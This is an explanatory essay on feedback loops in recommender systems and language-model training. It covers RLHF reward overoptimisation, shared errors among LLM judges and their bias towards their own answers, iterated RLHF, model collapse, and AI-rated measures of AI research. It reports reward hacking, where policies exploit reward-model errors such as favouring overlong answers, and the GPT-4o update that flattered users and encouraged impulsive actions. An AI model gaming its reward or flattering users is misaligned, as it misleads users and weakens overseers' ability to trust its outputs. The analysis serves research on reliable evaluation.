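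Another experiment did find an effect, but on feelings towards political opponents. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Showing more or less content that expressed hostility to the other party shifted users' feelings about that party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers chose which content to promote or demote, so the experiment measures how people respond to a feed, but not what happens when the feed learns from their response.

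Small effects in short experiments are evidence against rapid changes, but weaker evidence against slow ones. In Jiang and colleagues' linear model with b = 0, interest changes by only 3 per cent after 30 displays, whether k is 0.001 or −0.001. After 5,000 displays, it has grown 148-fold if k is positive and almost vanished if k is negative. No experiment lasting a few days could distinguish these cases. The model also gives no reason to expect a positive k.

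*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment from 2023, in which active American users were randomly assigned to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made opinions on some political issues more conservative, but did not significantly change which party they identified with. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it, probably because it had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch.

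This asymmetry also matters for the theory of retraining, because the basic version of performative prediction assumes that a model always produces the same data, no matter which models came before it. On X, however, people with the same chronological feed differed according to whether they had used the algorithm earlier. Going back to an old policy may therefore not return users to how they were before.

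## Language models trained and judged on their own outputs

A language model first learns to predict the next word in existing text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers then have it write answers and train it further on scores for those answers. The model therefore determines which answers are scored, just as a recommender determines which items users can click.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer y to a request x a score R(x, y). In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers y to another answer y′ is

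1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y′) − R(x, y))),

so an answer that scores one point higher should win 73 per cent of comparisons. The language model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model is the policy here, each answer is an action, and the score is the recorded reward.

### Selecting answers by their errors

A score s is the answer's quality q plus an error e. Suppose quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

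s × Cov(q, s) / Var(s) = s/2.

An answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point above average in quality, with scoring error making up the other point. These errors average zero over all answers, but they are positive on average among the high-scoring answers that training makes more common. Q-learning's maximization bias has the same cause.

If a person misreads one answer, they probably won't make the same mistake when the model writes a similar answer. A reward model gives the same wrong score every time, so training can build the mistake into the policy.

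A second judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's. If the first judge gives a score of 2 to an answer whose true score is 1, a second judge whose errors have the same variance and a correlation of 0.6 with the first judge's will give it 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 on average. An independent judge would give it 1 on average. A developer who took the 1.6 as confirmation would still overrate the answer by 0.6.

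Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of k judges has an error variance of 0.6 + 0.4/k, which never falls below 0.6. If a very large panel gives an answer an average score of 2, the answer's expected quality is 2/1.6 = 1.25. With the same average score from only ten independent judges, its expected quality would be 2/1.1 = 1.82.

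In this example, stricter selection still improves the answers. The best-scoring of ten answers has an expected quality of 1.1, and the best-scoring of a hundred has an expected quality of 1.8. Quality declines only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers used to train that model.

A reward model can misjudge answers longer than those it was trained on. Suppose quality rises by one point for every 100 words up to 300 words, then falls at the same rate. A reward model trained only on answers of up to 300 words may keep adding a point for every 100 words beyond that. If the policy's answers then grow from 300 to 500 words, their score rises from 3 to 5 while their quality falls from 3 to 1.

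This pattern is called overoptimisation. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the model's score, but true quality improves only for a while and then often declines. Developers commonly slow the decline by subtracting a penalty, so that the policy maximizes

R(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved.

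### Mistakes that models share

Many developers now use a language model as the judge, often choosing one from another company in the hope that it will make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' errors differ in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from several hundred models. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

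| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60 per cent | 33 per cent |

On HuggingFace, two models agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 8 points more often if they had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for company and architecture.

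Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random errors would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If the answer key had mistakes, two models that agreed on the right answer would also be counted as sharing an error. But if a judge and a writer both choose the same tempting wrong option, the judge will approve the mistake, so the agreement matters whatever its cause.

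In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well job applicants matched vacancies. For pairs of models from different companies, the differences between each model's ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, close to the 0.6 in the example above. This figure probably overstates how similar the models' errors are. If a person rates an applicant too low, that person's mistake is included in every model's difference from the rating.

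Kim and colleagues then had one model mark the others, treating its own answers as correct. In a hypothetical test of 100 four-option questions, the judge is right on 80 and picks the same option as another model on 60 per cent of the questions that both get wrong, so it marks those wrong answers as correct.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 77 |
| Only the judge right | 25 | 3 |
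| Only the other model right | 5 | 13 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 7 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 81 |

The judge overrates the weaker model by accepting nine of its errors and underrates the stronger one, mainly by rejecting correct answers to questions the judge itself got wrong. This shrinks the difference between the models from 30 points to 17. Kim and colleagues found this pattern with every judge they tested on Helm, and the inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

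Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges favour similar models when they mark free-text answers. Their measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A simplified version of the measure uses only whether each model's answer is right or wrong. Two independent models, each with 90 per cent accuracy, would agree in this sense on 82 per cent of questions. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

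Without seeing the correct answers, nine judges graded answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult problems in 14 subjects. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the judges, marked 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51 per cent.

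Across all the models, similarity to the judge had an average correlation of 0.84 with the judge's marks. Better models can be more similar to a good judge and also deserve higher marks, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlations then ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. The control used multiple-choice accuracy, which may not fully measure the quality of free-text answers, so part of the remaining correlation could reflect quality.

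Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, developers will find it harder to get an independent check from another model at the same time as people find it harder to spot the mistakes themselves. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may differ for current ones.

### Judges and their own answers

The judge and the writer are most closely related when the same language model does both jobs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews research on language models that favour their own text, or text from the same family of models, when acting as judges. Some of this work links the preference to how predictable the text is to the judge.

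A model may give its own answers higher scores because they are better, so higher scores alone don't show self-preference. Suppose a judge gives its own answers 8 out of 10 on average and a rival's answers 6. If trusted graders give the same answers 7.5 and 6, quality explains 1.5 points of the gap, and the judge favours itself by half a point. If the graders give them 7.5 and 5.5, the judge overrates both by half a point and has no self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses trusted judgments in this way to separate self-preference from answer quality.

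Hard questions also make self-preference difficult to measure, because a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to identify the right answer and may pick its own wrong answer for that reason alone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. If the figures were 40 and 35 per cent, only the 5-point difference would be self-preference.

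*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had a panel of models rank one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the rest of the panel ranked them, including judges whose answers were among the weakest. Terra, a GPT model, ranked its own answers above 93.7 per cent of competing ones. But when the study measured bias by scores instead of ranks, Terra seemed to be the judge most biased against itself. These results are compatible because a strict judge can give its own answers low scores and still rank them first.

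Comparing a judge with the rest of a panel can also make an impartial judge look biased. If the others all rank their own answers too high, they push the impartial judge's answer down, and its own ranking of that answer looks generous by comparison. The result for every judge is therefore stronger evidence of bias in the panel as a whole than in each member.

Separating self-preference from lack of knowledge is important for explaining why a judge errs, but it matters less for training. In either case, an error that the judge shares with the policy raises the score of a bad answer, and training then makes that answer more likely.

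### Fresh labels in every round

Developers can respond to overoptimisation by collecting on-policy data, here new human choices between the latest policy's answers, and retraining the reward model on it. In the answer-length example, people would now see 500-word answers, and their choices would teach the reward model that such answers are too long, correcting the mistake that the policy had learned to exploit.

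Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters. It supplied preferences for answers to 1,000 requests per round and also served as the standard of true quality.

In the first round, true quality collapsed once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, policies trained from the original starting point no longer collapsed this way. The gap between the policy's score and its true quality narrowed from round to round, although the gains diminished after the third round and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

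Part of this improvement came from training on the latest answers, not just from having more data. A reward model trained only on the newest labels led to much better policies, even though it had no more labels than the first round's model. Keeping the labels from all rounds worked best but took more computation. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one when the models were small, but worked almost as well as keeping all the labels with larger models.

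Restarting the policy in each round also mattered. In a version where each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model kept receiving new labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. When a policy has almost stopped writing a certain kind of answer, training has few examples of it to reward, as with the video site that stopped showing an item after a few early failures.

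Fresh labels could correct the reward model in this experiment because they were right by definition, but real people make systematic mistakes. If people prefer 500-word answers even when 300 words would serve them better, their new labels will reinforce the reward model's error. Each round can then produce longer answers and more labels that favour them, the same reinforcement bias as on the delivery platform with gamed ratings.

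### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, which developers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how user approval became part of the reward.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the model's memory of earlier conversations may have made sycophancy worse in some cases.

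A small change in the weights given to quality and approval can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 for quality and 0 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0 for quality and 1.5 for approval. With weights of 80 per cent on quality and 20 per cent on approval, the honest answer scores 0.8 overall and the flattering one 0.3. With equal weights, the honest answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours the flattering one.

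OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure user approval, partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test's errors were closely related to those in the new reward. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded positively.

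OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An answer can please someone at first and later leave them worse off, and short-term ratings don't record the later harm.

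The account is OpenAI's own early assessment and includes no experiment that removes one change at a time. It therefore supports the claim that approval ratings contributed to the problem, but not an estimate of how much. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release when qualitative evidence is bad enough, even if the A/B tests look good.

### Training on model-written text

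Language models can also learn from text that earlier models wrote, without anyone scoring it. This happens when developers generate training data on purpose, and when they collect web pages that contain such text. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned that each generation of models could be worse than the last, a decline that researchers call model collapse.

Errors build up across generations even when a model only has to learn one average, such as the average length of a sentence. The first generation estimates it from n human sentences, and each later generation estimates it from n sentences whose lengths vary around the previous estimate. Every generation adds its own sampling error to the errors it inherited, so the variance of the error grows in proportion to the number of generations.

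If developers instead keep all the earlier text and add n new sentences each time, the batch in generation t makes up 1/t of the data, and its sampling error adds 1/t² as much variance as the first batch did. The total variance is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times that of the first batch, which never exceeds 1.65 times. The table compares the error variance after 100 generations with its value after the first.

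| Data for each new generation | Variance of the error |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's text | 100 |
| 99 per cent previous model's text, 1 per cent new human text | 44 |
| 90 per cent previous model's text, 10 per cent new human text | 5.3 |
| All earlier text plus new text from the latest model | 1.6 |
| All earlier text plus new text from people | 0.01 |

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that full replacement inevitably leads to collapse in a related model with bell-shaped data, and argues that even 1 per cent of real data changes the outcome. In the example, 1 per cent stops the error from growing forever, but the variance levels off at 50 times its original value. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise reports that stability requires a sufficiently high share of real data.

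The proof also says little about the first few generations. It gives a lower bound on the distance between the true distribution and the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1, of

1 − exp(−T²d / (128πn)),

where T is the number of generations, d the effective number of dimensions and n the size of the smallest sample. With 1,000 dimensions and a million samples per generation, the bound is about 0.0002 after ten generations and 0.92 after a thousand. The actual distance could be larger, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

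Rare material can disappear much sooner. If one document in a thousand is in a rare dialect and each generation produces 1,000 documents, a generation has a 37 per cent chance of containing none in that dialect. Under full replacement, the dialect is then lost permanently, but the next model can still learn it if developers keep the human documents in the training data.

Whether a result counts as collapse depends on the definition. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several, including any increase in error, the loss of rare material and new content that the original data would not support. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it by comparison with a model trained on the same amount of natural data. The fourth row of the table would count as collapse under that definition, because its variance is more than 160 times that of the last row. It would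 not count under the more common definition, which requires models to get steadily worse until they are useless.

Keeping the original data when adding model-written text prevents runaway errors, but unscored text from the same model adds no new information about the world. Such text can become useful if something else selects or corrects it. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a model writes new requests and a stronger labeller, whose work has been verified, answers them. Each new model starts from the same base model and is trained on all the verified data so far, so earlier models' errors can affect it only through the requests they chose.

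### Checks that bring in outside information

Companies also use models to judge how much of their research models are taking over. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, the share of work Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

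Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that a Claude-based agent classified 15,000 tasks. A constant tendency to overrate Claude's role could not explain such a large rise in the ratings, but a tendency that grew as Claude produced a larger share of the records could explain part of it. Having people who had watched the work rate a random sample of tasks would help to test this.

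When Anthropic published the index, outside researchers were already studying the company's internal data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR cautioned that this might hold only for well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

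Automatic records are another source of outside information. In a study of its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic had a model classify users' sessions, then compared the labels with records of what happened on the computer. More than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code contained code changes. The label was therefore usually right when the model used it, but this figure does not measure how many sessions with code changes the model missed.

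A developer can test code written by a model by running it. Suppose a model solves 30 per cent of a set of problems, and all the correct programs pass the tests, but so do 5 per cent of the incorrect ones. About 90 per cent of the programs that pass are correct, so they make much better training data than the model's unfiltered output. But further training also rewards the incorrect programs that pass, and the tests have to improve as the policy learns to produce such programs.

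In mathematics, a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof regardless of which model wrote it. It can't check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, so someone still has to read it. For advice, the best evidence may be a measured outcome, such as whether a repair worked or a patient recovered. These outcomes arrive late. Other causes also affect them, so a developer would have to assign the competing answers at random to learn which one helped.

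Independent human labels are useful where none of these checks is available. The graders should not see the reward model's score or another model's evaluation, since people's ratings tend to shift towards ratings they have seen. They should also judge accuracy, with time to look things up, rather than say which answer they like. Otherwise they may make the same errors as the users who approved of flattery.

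A fairly small sample can reveal a large bias. If people grade 100 answers that the reward model scored 2 above average, and their errors are independent and as large as the reward model's, their average would be about 1, with a standard error of 0.12. The developer could then easily rule out both 2 and the related judge's score of 1.6. Kim and colleagues recommend a correction of this kind for every pair of judge and model. The developer has to repeat the correction after each round of training, because the new policy will have moved towards answers whose errors the old sample did not measure.
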